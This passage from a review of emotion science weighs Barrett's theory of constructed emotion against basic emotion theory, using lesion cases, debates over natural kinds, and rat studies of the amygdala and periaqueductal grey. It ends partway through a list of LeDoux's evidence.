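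One structure can also have several functions, which is the converse of degeneracy. The amygdala, for example, responds to disgusting pictures as well as frightened faces. Barrett and Lida describe something similar in single neurons, whose signals have a motor role when motor neurons receive them and a sensory role when sensory neurons do. If the amygdala has many functions, activity there does not show that someone is afraid. Nor does a lack of activity there show that someone is unafraid, if fear can also arise without the amygdala, as degeneracy would allow.

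Constructionists use degeneracy in an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Different sets of neurons produce different instances of fear.
2. A fear mechanism would have to use the same set of neurons every time.
3. Therefore there is no fear mechanism.

Some of Barrett's opponents expected a common set of neurons, or at least a common network, and the argument is fair against them. But a mechanism can tolerate variation. In the genetic code, the same cellular machinery reads all four DNA sequences even though they differ. A fear mechanism might likewise involve different neurons on different occasions while keeping the same overall organisation. Critics would still have to find that organisation, but the variation alone does not rule it out.

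### Patient S.M. and the twins

Researchers often cite Adolphs's patient S.M., whose amygdala was damaged by Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, describes a study of a patient with this kind of damage who had normal intelligence and language but had trouble learning to fear things and recognising fear in faces. S.M. showed no fear of snakes, spiders or haunted houses, and none when someone held her up at knifepoint.

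The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage panicked after one deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. S.M. was calm beforehand but was crying for help within seconds. All three women gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks. They called the feeling panic and said it was completely new to them. Only 3 of 12 healthy participants panicked, although many of the 12, unlike the patients, had begun to sweat before the gas arrived. The researchers suggested that a healthy amygdala may normally inhibit panic.

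The experiment shows that people can feel intense fear without a working amygdala, but it is less clear that it shows degeneracy. S.M. lost her fear of one kind of danger, such as snakes, and kept her fear of another, which is what we would expect if separate mechanisms dealt with each. If her brain could assemble fear from many different sets of neurons, it is puzzling that no other set took over when she met a snake. A patient with the same damage who feared snakes as other people do would be better evidence of degeneracy.

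The other two women were identical twins with closely matching damage. Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues later gave them isoproterenol, a drug that acts much like adrenaline and makes people feel breathless and notice their heart pounding (*Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, 2016). Both twins became anxious, but only one panicked. Of the 15 healthy women given the drug, 4 panicked. The twin who panicked rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10, while her sister reported none.

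Barrett and Lida cite an earlier study of these twins as evidence that the neural signals behind an emotion can vary. A constructionist could also point out that two women with the same genes and similar brain damage responded differently to the same drug. But a mechanism for detecting suffocation would respond less strongly in someone who did not feel breathless, which may explain the difference. Khalsa and colleagues also caution that part of the amygdala may have survived in both women, and that their brains may have rewired to compensate. In that case, the results would show what a brain can do after an injury, but not necessarily how a healthy brain produces fear.

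### Would memory disappear too?

An argument that rules out a fear mechanism because it involves different neurons on different occasions may rule out too much. Sight relies mainly on the retina's cones in bright light and on its rods in near darkness, but nobody concludes that vision has no mechanism. Memory would also have no mechanism if a mechanism had to use the same neurons each time, since a person may remember a telephone number by its sound on one day and by the movement of their fingers on another.

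The argument also threatens parts of Barrett's own theory. She could exempt affect, since *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* reports that affect has a neural basis common to different emotion categories. However, a region can be active in several emotions while different neurons within it are active in each. Concepts are harder to exempt, because if the brain assembles an emotion concept afresh on each occasion, the neurons involved should differ even when the concept has the same name. Yet Barrett and Lida treat categorisation as a single process, saying that the same computational principles govern every case. If Barrett can identify categorisation by its computation rather than its neurons, basic emotion theorists can identify a fear mechanism in the same way.

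Barrett accepts the conclusion that her critics present as absurd. She and Lida say that the brain constructs each memory and perception from more basic ingredients, and that neither memory nor perception has a dedicated mechanism. When Adolphs proposed that scientists use "emotion" exactly as they use "vision" or "memory", Barrett answered that the two sides understand those words differently as well. On her view, people remember and see without having a separate faculty for either.

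This is consistent, and there is good evidence that remembering involves reconstruction. But a brain can construct each memory and still have parts specialised for the task. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides have great difficulty forming new memories of events, though they can still learn new skills. Damage to the primary visual cortex can make people blind while leaving their hearing intact. If fear is constructed only in the sense that memory and vision are, it could also depend on specialised parts of the brain.

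Barrett's appeal to degeneracy has a further difficulty. To say that two sets of neurons both produce fear, she has to treat the results as the same outcome. If the results are the same because both protect a person from a threat, Adolphs can define fear by that function and accept any amount of variation in the neurons.

Barrett replies that the functions of an emotion vary too. In her answer to Adolphs, she notes that people may tremble, freeze, scream, hide, attack or even laugh when afraid, and says that different circuits control different actions. But different actions may serve the same function, since hiding and attacking may both be ways of protecting oneself. Her case is stronger for anger, whose functions seem to have less in common.

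She can hold that several sets of neurons could serve one goal in one situation, and that the goals themselves differ across the whole category. Her argument then becomes a different one:

1. Instances of an emotion such as anger have no function in common.
2. A single mechanism for anger would have to serve some common function.
3. Therefore no single mechanism produces anger.

This version of the argument is better because it does not require a mechanism to use the same neurons each time. But variation in the brain no longer supports its conclusion. Barrett has to show that the functions differ, which brain scans alone can't do. Even if she succeeds, there may still be mechanisms for narrower tasks, such as escaping a predator or getting air.

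### What exactly varies?

Both versions of the argument depend on a claim about variation. Loaiza (2020), in *Emotions and the Problem of Variability*, considers this claim too poorly defined to support such conclusions. Loaiza starts from Scarantino's formulation, which holds that emotion categories do not correspond one to one with patterns of response, and that the responses in an emotion are only loosely coordinated.

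The claim about correspondence covers five kinds of response: brain activity, bodily changes, behaviour, expression and experience. If it means that correspondence fails in all five, then a single reliable link between fear and some behaviour would refute it, however much people's brains differed. If it means only that correspondence fails in at least one, it is almost impossible to deny, since everyone accepts that expressions vary. Loaiza points out that researchers have not agreed on which kinds of response matter most.

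Correspondence can also fail in two ways. One emotion may have several patterns, or one pattern may occur in several emotions. If fear had three patterns and each occurred only in fear, a scientist could still recognise fear from any of them, but she could not use a pattern shared by fear and anger to tell the two apart.

Loaiza distinguishes several accounts of what counts as a pattern in the brain, and the evidence looks different under each.

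| What instances of an emotion would have to share | Evidence that Loaiza discusses |
|---|---|
| Activity in a particular region | Regions once linked to a single emotion also respond to others |
| An inherited network that other mammals also have | Some animal studies support such networks, but an imaging study of people found general-purpose networks instead |
| A pattern of activity across the whole brain | Classifiers can identify emotions better than chance, but researchers disagree about what this explains |

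The claim about coordination is also unclear. Researchers have not settled whether a rise in heart rate must accompany faster breathing, sweating or both, or how strong the correlation must be. Loaiza adds that some differences between studies of bodily responses may reflect how intense the emotions were, in which case they would not show that the emotion itself takes different forms. Claims about behaviour, by contrast, risk being true by definition. If fear is defined as a readiness to protect oneself, then it is not a discovery that frightened people are ready to protect themselves.

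The individual findings stand despite these criticisms. Lindquist and colleagues, for example, said exactly what a fear region would have to do, then reported finding none. The problem arises when constructionists generalize from such results to the claim that variation is the norm, because any two events in the brain will differ if researchers look closely enough. Even two blinks are unlikely to involve identical activity. So constructionists need to say how much variation a fear mechanism could produce, and their critics need to say how much would lead them to give up the claim that one exists.

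### Could people learn their fear mechanisms?

Majeed accepts that instances of fear vary in the brain but denies that this variation supports construction over specialised mechanisms. Philosophers call such mechanisms modules, each of which handles one kind of input and is largely unaffected by the person's general knowledge. Fear of flying is a common example, because someone can be terrified on a plane while believing that it is safe.

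Most defenders of emotion modules have assumed that people inherit them. If natural selection had built a fear module into the human brain, it should be much the same in everyone, and researchers should be able to find it. Majeed thinks the evidence of variation counts against inherited modules, not against modules as such. He proposes that emotions come from developmental modules, specialised systems that form as a person grows up.

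He takes his account of the process from the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith. An infant begins with brain systems that suit some kinds of input better than others but are not reserved for them. Her body, genes, surroundings and culture lead her to process some inputs more often. The circuits that handle these inputs become faster, more automatic and less sensitive to activity elsewhere in the brain. Reading develops in a similar way. No one is born with a system for reading, but most literate adults cannot look at a familiar word without reading it.

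On this account, a girl who was bitten by a dog and a boy who nearly drowned may develop differently organised fear mechanisms. If researchers averaged scans from many such people, they might find no common fear network even though each person had their own.

Majeed's main evidence is the brain's plasticity, its capacity to reorganise itself with experience. Plasticity shows that such modules could form, but not that fear modules do, and he acknowledges that he has not fully defended the idea. The comparison with reading also raises a doubt, because literate adults tend to recognise words with much the same patch of cortex, although they learned to read in different places and languages. A learned system can therefore vary little in location from person to person, so Majeed needs to explain why fear would vary more. He also expects experience to change the brain more than it changes the nervous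 system's control of the heart and lungs, so the variation in bodily responses may need a separate explanation.

### Learned mechanism or construction?

Barrett and Majeed agree that experience wires the brain, but they disagree about whether it produces networks specific to emotions. Majeed suggests studying the same people repeatedly over several years. If a woman who is afraid of spiders has a developmental module, her fear should involve much the same network each time, whereas Barrett allows the network to change considerably from one context to another. Neither expects the network involved in the woman's fear of spiders to match the one behind her worries about the economic effects of a pandemic.

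A stable network would not settle the question, because Barrett could say that the woman's brain keeps making similar predictions in similar situations. Kassam and colleagues, whose classifier recognised emotions in actors' brains, also accepted that constructed emotions could have identifiable patterns. Researchers would need to vary the context widely, for instance by showing the woman a spider when she is rested and when she is exhausted, and when she can and cannot leave the room. They would also need to scan her while she is angry, disgusted or physically active. A network that appeared in all her encounters with spiders but not in these other states would be good evidence for a mechanism specific to this fear. If it also appeared whenever her heart raced, it would be a general-purpose network.

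No existing study comes close to this. Azari and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each person, but their participants only imagined frightening scenes, and the researchers did not design the study to test whether a person's patterns stay the same for years.

A positive result would contradict Barrett's claim that emotions have no specialised mechanisms, but would be compatible with much of what she says about learning and culture. Researchers would also have to explain why different people's networks all count as fear mechanisms. Majeed suggests that these networks may have the same functional profile, since different structures can do the same job. But he acknowledges that the experiences that make people's brains differ might also make their emotions function differently.

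## What would make an emotion a natural kind?

If fear involves different brain networks in different people, and perhaps has different functions, it is not obvious why all these cases should count as fear. Philosophers would ask whether fear is a natural kind, a category that reflects real structure in the world. Barrett argued in 2006 that emotion categories are not natural kinds. Whether she was right depends partly on how we define a natural kind, because an emotion such as anger can meet one standard but fail another.

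### Three standards

The strictest standard is a shared essence, a property that every member of the kind has and that makes it a member. Gold meets this standard because having 79 protons is what makes an atom gold.

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser standard, the homeostatic property cluster. Members of such a kind share many properties, none of them necessary, because some mechanism tends to keep those properties together. Boyd uses "homeostatic" as a metaphor, taken from processes such as those that keep body temperature steady. Scarantino and Griffiths (2011), in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, give the example of tropical rainforests, which tend to have many species, a closed canopy and poor soil. A forest with richer soil could still be a rainforest. These properties tend to occur together partly because latitude affects climate.

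A more modest standard requires only that findings about some members of a category apply to the others well enough for some scientific purpose. Aristotelian astronomers put everything beyond the moon into one category, "superlunary objects", which fails this standard because studying Mars reveals little about a distant star. The category "pet" is no use to a geneticist, who can't learn much about goldfish from dogs, but it may be useful to a psychologist who studies how people treat the animals they live with.

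| Standard | What anger would need | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared essence | Something present in all anger and in nothing else | The same neural circuit is active in a driver who shouts and an executive who seethes in silence, and never in someone who is not angry |
| Homeostatic property cluster | Properties that often occur together because of some mechanism | Scowling, higher blood pressure and an urge to attack tend to occur together, and interfering with one mechanism makes all of them less likely |
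| Enough prediction for some purpose | Findings that apply to new cases | Knowing that someone is angry helps to predict what she will do, even when researchers already know her situation and her affect |

### Which standard did Barrett use?

In *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006), Barrett describes two ways in which anger could be a natural kind. Its instances could share a set of observable properties, or they could have the same underlying cause, whatever they looked like.

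Barrett cites Boyd when she discusses observable properties, but her requirements are stricter than his. She writes that for anger to be a natural kind, all its instances should have a characteristic facial display, cardiovascular pattern and voluntary action. She calls such properties, "in a sense", necessary and defining, which is a requirement Boyd's account is meant to avoid. So she applies something close to the essence standard, even though she uses the vocabulary of clusters.

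Her argument about causes is more careful. She acknowledges that angry people could behave very differently and still share an anger mechanism. To test for one, she assumes, as she says psychologists generally do, that the pattern in people's responses reflects the mechanisms that produced them. If fear and sadness had separate mechanisms, questionnaires should distinguish them clearly. But people's reports of unpleasant emotions correlate so highly that a scale for sadness often measures little that a scale for fear does not.

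In *Core Affect and Natural Affective Kinds*, Scarantino (2009) rejects this assumption because one mechanism can produce different responses in different circumstances. An angry person may stare and bare her teeth, but in a long marital quarrel she may keep her face still and avoid eye contact. A man who is unconsciously angry with a more successful sibling may show it only by not mentioning a business opportunity. Scarantino agrees that such examples rule out an essence, but they neither rule out nor support a common mechanism.

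Species meet the essence standard no better than anger does. As Scarantino and Griffiths point out, any bird book describes species whose members vary greatly, and some groups overlap so much that ornithologists call them a "species complex". Yet biologists can learn about wolves in general by examining a few wolves. If a category as useful as the wolf has no essence, the lack of one is little evidence that anger is not a natural kind.

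In her later work, Barrett accepts the point about species and argues that psychologists should apply Darwin's population thinking to emotions too. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a standard pattern of anger. But species are also a leading example of Boyd's clusters, since interbreeding and common ancestry keep the properties of wolves together. Population thinking therefore gives Barrett a reason to abandon the essence standard, but to deny that anger is a natural kind, she needs evidence that it isn't such a cluster.

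### Are the correlations too weak for a cluster?

Barrett's 2006 review offers evidence on whether emotions are clusters of properties. If anger were such a cluster, an angry person's face, voice, body, behaviour and feelings should tend to change together. No study had measured all five at once, but many had measured two or three, and their results ranged from modest correlations to none, or even negative ones.

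The strongest links were between people's faces and their reports of how they felt. One study found effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.52 for anger and sadness, and another found 0.73 and 0.74 for amusement and sadness. Barrett compares these with effect sizes from 0.76 to 0.90 for how pleasant and how intense an experience was. She suspects that some of the apparent links for particular emotions were effects of pleasantness or arousal.

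Basic emotion theorists explain the weak correlations by saying that people hide their expressions, that emotions in the laboratory are mild, and that the face and the heart respond at different times. Barrett accepts that any of these explanations may be correct, but thinks it equally plausible that the clusters do not exist.

Boyd gives no minimum correlation for a cluster, and a common cause can produce surprisingly weak ones. Suppose an anger mechanism's activity correlates at 0.5 with scowling and at 0.5 with blood pressure, and nothing else connects the two. Scowling and blood pressure will then correlate at only

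0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If the mechanism makes some people shout and others go silent, shouting and silence will be negatively correlated although they have the same cause.

Averaging over all episodes of anger may also hide a smaller, tighter cluster. Suppose scowling and blood pressure correlate at 0.8 in a quarter of angry episodes and not at all in the rest. If both groups have the same averages and spread, the correlation across all episodes will be 0.2. A researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that anger has no coordinated response, even though one kind of anger has a strongly coordinated response.

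These possibilities weaken Barrett's case against mechanisms, but they do not make everyday anger a good cluster. If scowling and blood pressure correlate at 0.2, one poorly predicts the other, whatever the reason. Barrett also has an explanation for such weak correlations that needs no hidden mechanism. An emotion may consist of its parts rather than cause them, as a household's standard of living consists of its income, housing and health. The parts could then be related in any way, or not at all.

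Barrett accepts that emotional responses exist and probably evolved, but doubts that anger, sadness and fear are useful categories for science. Their usefulness for prediction may differ between sciences. A physiologist predicting blood pressure may do better with categories based on what a person is about to do, such as fighting or freezing, but a political scientist predicting which news stories voters will read may still find "anger" useful.

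### Griffiths divides emotion

The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in *What Emotions Really Are* (1997) that the general category of emotion is not a natural kind. He took his method from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a word such as "water" refers to whatever the stuff in rivers and lakes really is, even if speakers have never heard of hydrogen. Pober (2018), in *What Emotions Really Are (In the Theory of Constructed Emotions)*, explains that for Griffiths "fear" likewise refers to whatever causes fearful behaviour, so philosophers need neuroscience to find out what fear is.

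Griffiths concluded that "emotion" covers at least three things. Some emotions are affect programs, which are the quick, automatic and coordinated responses that Ekman described and that other primates share. Others, such as envy and resentment, last longer and depend on more complex information. He called the rest "socially sustained pretences", in which people follow their culture's model of how someone in such a state behaves. An example is "going postal", American slang for a violent outburst that follows a script people know from real and fictional cases.

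Griffiths later had doubts about his last two groups, but his argument still holds without them if some emotions differ deeply from affect programs. In that case, a discovery about the fear someone feels when a floor gives way may reveal nothing about envy, and "emotion" would be as unhelpful a category for psychologists as "superlunary object" was for astronomers.

Barrett and Griffiths both thought that psychologists had relied too much on the everyday word "emotion", but Griffiths still expected affect programs to be natural kinds. He also suspected that some individual emotions, such as anger and love, might need to be split into more than one kind. Scarantino developed this suggestion into an alternative to Barrett's theory.

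### Scarantino's alternative

In 2006, Barrett thought that affect was a more promising natural kind than fear or anger. Scarantino replies that it is no better a candidate, because it is a much more varied category. People are always in some state of affect, so the category includes every emotion as well as fatigue, sleep, serenity and concentration. Findings about affect in a terrified person may not apply at all to affect in a tired one. Even if bodily responses differ more clearly between pleasant and unpleasant emotions than between anger and fear, he says, that would at most make "positive emotion" and "negative emotion" natural kinds.

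This is a fair objection to anyone who rejects fear as a category because it is too varied and then recommends affect instead. But affect may be more like temperature than like a class of events. Soup and stars both have a temperature and little else in common, yet physicists can say much about temperature. Constructionists could likewise look for general laws about how pleasantness changes, without expecting pleasant states to be alike in other ways. The objection also matters less to the current theory, which no longer treats affect as the material from which emotions are made.

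**"Basic" has three meanings.** Scarantino and Griffiths distinguish them as follows:

- An emotion category is conceptually basic if it is at the level that people find easiest to use, as "chair" is easier than "furniture". Children tend to learn such words first, and "anger" is probably one of them.
- An emotion is biologically basic if it evolved and has distinctive biological markers.
- An emotion is psychologically basic if it contains no other emotion and is not a variety of one. The psychologist Robert Plutchik, for example, thought that eight emotions combine to form all the others, as primary colours do.

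An emotion can be basic in one of these ways but not the others. For example, children learn the word "anger" early, but this is not evidence that anger evolved.

Scarantino and Griffiths also point out that a natural kind can have parts. Water is a natural kind in chemistry, for example, even though it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. So anger could be a natural kind even if Barrett is right that the brain assembles it from general-purpose ingredients. But all water has the same ingredients in the same proportions, while Barrett expects the mix in anger to vary between occasions. Her case against anger being a natural kind has to rest on that variation, not just on anger having ingredients.

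**Everyday and scientific categories serve different purposes.** Finding out what English speakers mean by "fear" is a different project from finding the categories that best explain emotional behaviour. Biologists can study how different peoples classify animals without adopting any of their classifications. Psychologists have already divided "memory" into several kinds, and they do not abandon a finding about short-term memory because it is false of childhood memories.

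Scarantino thinks that Ekman and Barrett both blurred this distinction. Ekman used the everyday words "fear" and "anger" for his affect programs, so any fear without a typical expression looked like a counterexample. Barrett collected many of these. Scarantino says they show that everyday fear is not a single natural kind, but that it could still contain one or more natural kinds.

**Basic emotion theory can be revised.** Scarantino and Griffiths attach a small "B" to "fear" and "anger" to mark the biologically basic forms. Basic fear includes the fear people feel when they suddenly lose their footing, but not a writer's unconscious fear of failure. Ekman had listed markers of a basic emotion, such as quick onset, short duration, distinctive physiology and presence in other primates, but was inconsistent about whether any was essential. The revised theory treats them as a cluster, so an episode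 can lack some and still be basic fear. The everyday word "fear" may then cover several mechanisms, perhaps one for outside threats and another for suffocation, as the case of S.M. suggests.

Scarantino and Griffiths say that basic fear would be in doubt if episodes with most of the markers turned out to have little in common in the brain. Their proposal would have failed if researchers found few useful generalisations about such episodes. The test has to include properties that researchers did not use to choose the episodes, because anyone who selects only quick, brief episodes with a typical expression will find that speed, brevity and expression go together.

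Barrett's 2006 evidence does not refute this version, partly because the version is narrower. It no longer covers most of what people call fear, and Barrett already accepts that mammals have circuits for freezing and fleeing. The remaining disagreement is about whether anything coordinates such actions with facial movements, other bodily changes and experience. Scarantino and Griffiths have defended a research programme but not yet shown that it works, and they regard the scientific usefulness of their basic emotions as an open question.

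### How far should the division go?

Once researchers divide fear into narrower kinds, it is hard to see where they should stop. They could separate fear of animals from fear of heights, then fear of snakes from fear of spiders, and end with a single episode of one person's fear of one snake. Each division makes the members of each kind more alike. If the process has no natural end, every instance becomes its own kind, and Scarantino's view turns into an extreme version of Barrett's.

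Scarantino has a rule that prevents some needless splitting of kinds. A natural kind must be the largest group whose members share the relevant cluster of properties for the same reason. "Tigers in the western hemisphere" is not a natural kind, because tigers elsewhere share the same properties. Likewise, if people respond to grass snakes and adders in the same way, there is no reason to treat the two fears as separate kinds.

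The need for prediction also limits how finely emotions can usefully be divided. People who are afraid of blood often faint at the sight of it because their blood pressure falls, which seldom happens to people who are afraid of snakes. Separating these fears helps a doctor predict who needs to lie down. But a category with only one member cannot be used for prediction, because a finding about that member applies to no others.

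These rules do not always give a single answer. Fear of blood and fear of snakes may affect blood pressure differently, but both lead people to avoid what they fear. A doctor may need to separate them, while a psychologist who studies avoidance may not. Boyd accepts that kinds are natural relative to the purposes of a particular science. This gives scientists' interests a role, as Barrett says, but they affect only what scientists choose to predict, not whether people faint at the sight of blood.

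The rules also do not guarantee that a useful level exists. Researchers could test this by predicting new people's responses from the broad category "fear", then from types of fear, and then from each person's own history. If the types predicted best, Scarantino's approach would have succeeded. If predictions kept improving until each person had a separate category, the results would fit Majeed's idea that people develop their own fear mechanisms. If even a person's past fears of snakes predicted the next one poorly, Barrett would have the better case.

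### What would emotions be if the theory were true?

Pober asks what kind of thing an emotion would be if Barrett's theory were largely correct. He does not try to decide whether the evidence favours the theory.

His answer depends on a distinction between what makes something what it is and how it came to be that way. A man is an uncle because of his relation to his sibling's child, so nobody could discover that he is one by examining his body. A glass is fragile because of its internal structure. Although a factory gave it that structure, its fragility consists in the structure itself.

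Pober argues that on Barrett's version of the theory, emotions are more like being an uncle. Barrett says that a person can be afraid from an observer's perspective, so the emotion involves a relation between two people. If emotion is any sort of kind, it is a social kind. A social kind can still be scientific. Scarantino and Griffiths allow that "feudal economy" may be a natural kind in sociology, because feudal economies have many properties in common. On Boyd's account, a shared social practice can be the mechanism that keeps such properties together. Barrett could therefore claim that anger is a cluster kind held together by the way communities teach and use the concept, if the cluster is strong enough.

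Pober worries that such an account would explain too little about individual minds. Griffiths had made a similar complaint about defining emotions by the problems they evolved to solve. Knowing that fear protects animals from predators reveals little about how it does so. Likewise, a psychologist who knew how a community uses the word "anger" would not thereby know how an angry person's brain works, or how much control she has over what she does.

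Pober therefore revises the theory so that people can create emotions only in themselves, by categorising themselves as being in an emotional state. They may learn the concepts from other people, but that learning is a cause of the emotion and not part of it. The emotion itself consists in a process within one brain. He also treats the result of this process as a "seeming" and not a belief. A man can seem angry to himself while refusing to believe that he is, just as two lines in an optical illusion can seem unequal to someone who knows that they are equal.

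Pober therefore reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Griffiths. He suggests that the general category of emotion is a natural kind, because all emotions come from one mechanism, categorisation focused on affect, and share properties such as motivating actions that help to regulate the body. He takes no position on whether anger and fear are also natural kinds.

Pober's account relies heavily on the focus on affect to distinguish emotions from other mental states, because Barrett thinks the brain uses the same process of categorisation to perceive a bee. If affect is part of all experience, as Barrett and Lida now say, Pober needs a way to tell when categorisation is focused on it. Otherwise, his mechanism may produce perceptions and thoughts as readily as emotions.

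Pober also proposes that the concepts of some basic emotions are innate and that other mammals share them. A dog could then be afraid of fireworks without any help from an observer. Pober thinks cultures could still connect the same innate concept to different ideas. But Barrett rejects innate emotion concepts, and an inborn concept of fear that makes a dog hide and tremble is not very different from the evolved fear mechanism she set out to replace.

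## Do subcortical circuits produce emotions without concepts?

Panksepp believed that people and other mammals share inherited mechanisms deep in the brain for fear and several other emotions. If he was right, a dog can be afraid of fireworks without any concept of fear. Barrett accepts that mammals inherit circuits for freezing and fleeing, but she denies that these are circuits for fear.

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, and neuroscientists call the structures beneath it subcortical. The lowest is the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Its upper part contains the periaqueductal grey, a column of neurons that helps to organise freezing and flight. Just above the brainstem is the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones and contains cells involved in attack. The amygdala receives signals from the senses and sends signals to the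 hypothalamus and brainstem. When a rat learns that a tone comes before a shock, connections in its amygdala change, and the tone alone can then make it freeze.

### Panksepp's seven systems

*Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (Panksepp, 2011) describes seven emotional systems: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. Panksepp capitalises the names because he does not claim that the systems exactly match the everyday words. In his view, each system is a subcortical network that produces a type of behaviour and a raw feeling. Learning connects these responses to new triggers, and human thought develops them into emotions such as shame and jealousy.

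Panksepp's first line of evidence comes from electrical stimulation. Stimulating certain parts of the brain makes an animal perform a whole pattern of behaviour, such as an attack, with the bodily changes that normally go with it. The physiologist Walter Hess produced rage in cats by stimulating the hypothalamus. He called it "sham rage", but according to Panksepp, Hess privately believed the cats were angry and chose the term so that behaviourists would not dismiss his work.

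Animals also learn to turn some kinds of brain stimulation on and others off, and they return to places where they received the first kind and avoid places where they received the second. Rats make long calls at about 22 kilohertz in unpleasant situations and short chirps at about 50 kilohertz in pleasant ones. Panksepp reports that rats would work to stimulate every brain site where stimulation produced chirps.

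He adds that all seven kinds of behaviour, even rough-and-tumble play, survive if surgeons remove the neocortex, which is most of the cortex, early in an animal's life. Finally, when doctors stimulate similar brain areas in people, the patients report strong feelings that generally match the animals' behaviour. Feelings caused by stimulating the periaqueductal grey fade soon after the current stops.

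### From a circuit to an emotion

To get from these findings to the conclusion that a rat feels fear, Panksepp needs four claims:

1. A subcortical circuit organises a behaviour, such as flight.
2. Activity in the circuit puts the rat in a state that it will work to end or avoid.
3. The rat feels this state.
4. What it feels is a form of fear, and not just something unpleasant.

The stimulation experiments support the claims about behaviour and about what animals work to avoid. Most of the dispute is about whether the animals feel anything and, if so, what.

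Panksepp argues that if feelings arose only when the cortex registered activity in deeper regions, stimulating the cortex should be the easiest way to make animals seek or avoid a current. Instead, the current needed is lowest in the deepest regions. But a small current in the brainstem might set off activity across the brain, including whatever activity produces the feeling, so the place where a current works most easily need not be where the feeling arises.

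Removing the cortex is a better test because it eliminates that possibility, at least for the neocortex. However, it mainly shows that the behaviour survives. An animal that lost its neocortex early in life may also have reorganised the rest of its brain, so it might use subcortical regions for things a normal animal does with its cortex.

### Do the circuits only control actions?

Barrett objects to calling any of these circuits emotional. In her dialogue with Adolphs, she says there may be shared circuits for actions, but a scientist who calls them fear circuits has added an inference about the animal's goal. Adolphs cites work on particular cells in the hypothalamus that take part in aggression, and on a circuit that responds to a looming shadow and runs from the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, to the periaqueductal grey. Barrett agrees that the work is exciting but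 interprets it differently. She cites a study of the basolateral amygdala in which, she says, neurons tracked how fast rats were moving, whether or not there was a threat.

*When scientific paradigms lead to tunnel vision* (Paré and Quirk, 2017) describes that study in detail. Hungry rats had to leave a nest to fetch food from an open arena, where a mechanical predator called Robogator lunged at them and snapped its jaws. In an earlier experiment, rats with an inactivated amygdala ignored the robot, as if they had lost their fear. If amygdala neurons signal threat, they should have fired most when the robot was close.

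Most of the neurons did the opposite. The most common type, which outnumbered the other by about ten to one, fired more while a rat hesitated in the nest and less once it set out. These cells were almost silent when the rat was near the robot, even as it ran away. They behaved similarly in two other tasks that involved no explicit threat or reward. Their firing fell as a rat moved forward faster and rose when it backed away. Barrett says the neurons fired more when rats began to forage, whereas Paré and Quirk report that most fired less. Either way, their activity was related to movement, so activity in the amygdala is not by itself a sign of fear.

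Paré and Quirk suggest that the amygdala restrains an animal from engaging with its surroundings. If so, rats without a working amygdala might approach the robot because they have lost this restraint rather than a threat signal. *A Selective Cortico‐Limbic Network Organizes Behavior During Reward Seeking Under Threat* fits this suggestion. Inactivating the basolateral amygdala made rats less cautious under threat, but it also made well-fed rats spend more time near a reward when there was no threat.

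The same group later reanalysed its recordings in *Basolateral Amygdala Neurons Are Activated During Threat Expectation* (2019) and found that the robot excited only 4.5 per cent of the main type of neuron. Two-thirds of those neurons also responded to harmless stimuli. But activity generally rose when a rat expected the robot, so it reflected more than the rat's current speed. Both Barrett and Adolphs could accept this result. Prediction is central to Barrett's theory, and a state that begins before the predator appears and makes a rat hesitate fits Adolphs's functional criteria for fear.

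Another group found that the robot excited about a quarter of the amygdala neurons it recorded. The two groups may have sampled different parts of the amygdala, which contains several clusters of cells with different functions. The second group also recorded from the periaqueductal grey, where Panksepp's theory would lead us to look. *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats* reports that 22 of the 94 neurons recorded there, from five rats, fired within half a second when the robot approached, but not in sessions before or after the robot was there. The researchers then used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to switch on neurons in the periaqueductal grey. Rats that had never encountered the robot fled, and activity in the amygdala increased.

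Barrett would say that the neurons could still be part of a circuit for running away. The amygdala study is therefore a good argument against reading fear directly from amygdala activity, but a weak one against Panksepp, who places the core of his emotional systems lower in the brain. Barrett's reply also doesn't explain why a rat later avoids the place where it received the current, since a circuit that only moved the legs would not produce that avoidance. Her best explanation is that the stimulation changed the rat's affect as well as its movements, but then she has to accept that the circuit does more than control actions.

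### Does the animal feel anything?

Panksepp thinks it would be very strange if rewards and punishments, which people feel, worked on animals without being felt. He says nobody has shown that rewards and punishments are typically unconscious in people. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes cases in which they can be unconscious. Under some conditions, people addicted to cocaine work for infusions of the drug and choose them over salt water even when the dose is too low for them to notice any effect. He also cites the drinking experiments, in which flashing faces too briefly for people to notice changed how much they drank but not the mood they reported. He adds that the effect appeared only in people who were thirsty beforehand.

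Berridge concludes that the core processes of emotion and motivation, which he writes in quotation marks as "liking", "wanting" and "fear", can occur with or without feeling. This supports Panksepp's belief that people and animals share emotional mechanisms, but it weakens his argument that animals must feel emotions. If a person can work for a drug without noticing any pleasure, a rat might work for electrical stimulation of its brain without feeling any. But the human cases are unusual and involve very weak stimuli. The currents that make a cat attack or a rat flee are much more like the strong stimuli that people normally feel.

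Berridge also criticises Barrett, who wrote in *How Emotions Are Made* that a growling dog is "almost certainly" not angry because it lacks human emotion concepts. He takes her to mean that emotion requires language-based reasoning. That overstates her view, since she does not think emotion concepts require language, but it does not affect his main objection. If a core process can push people towards or away from a drink without changing how they say they feel, research on emotion cannot depend on what its subjects can say about themselves.

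LeDoux, whose experiments helped to make the amygdala famous as a "fear centre", separates feeling from defence more sharply. LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, define fear as the conscious feeling of being in danger. They accept that people and animals inherit "defensive survival circuits", which detect threats and control responses such as freezing. But they think a person feels afraid only when general-purpose networks in the cortex represent the danger, the body's reaction and the person herself as the one in danger. They offer four kinds of evidence:

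- People's reports of fear correlate poorly with their behaviour and bodily responses.
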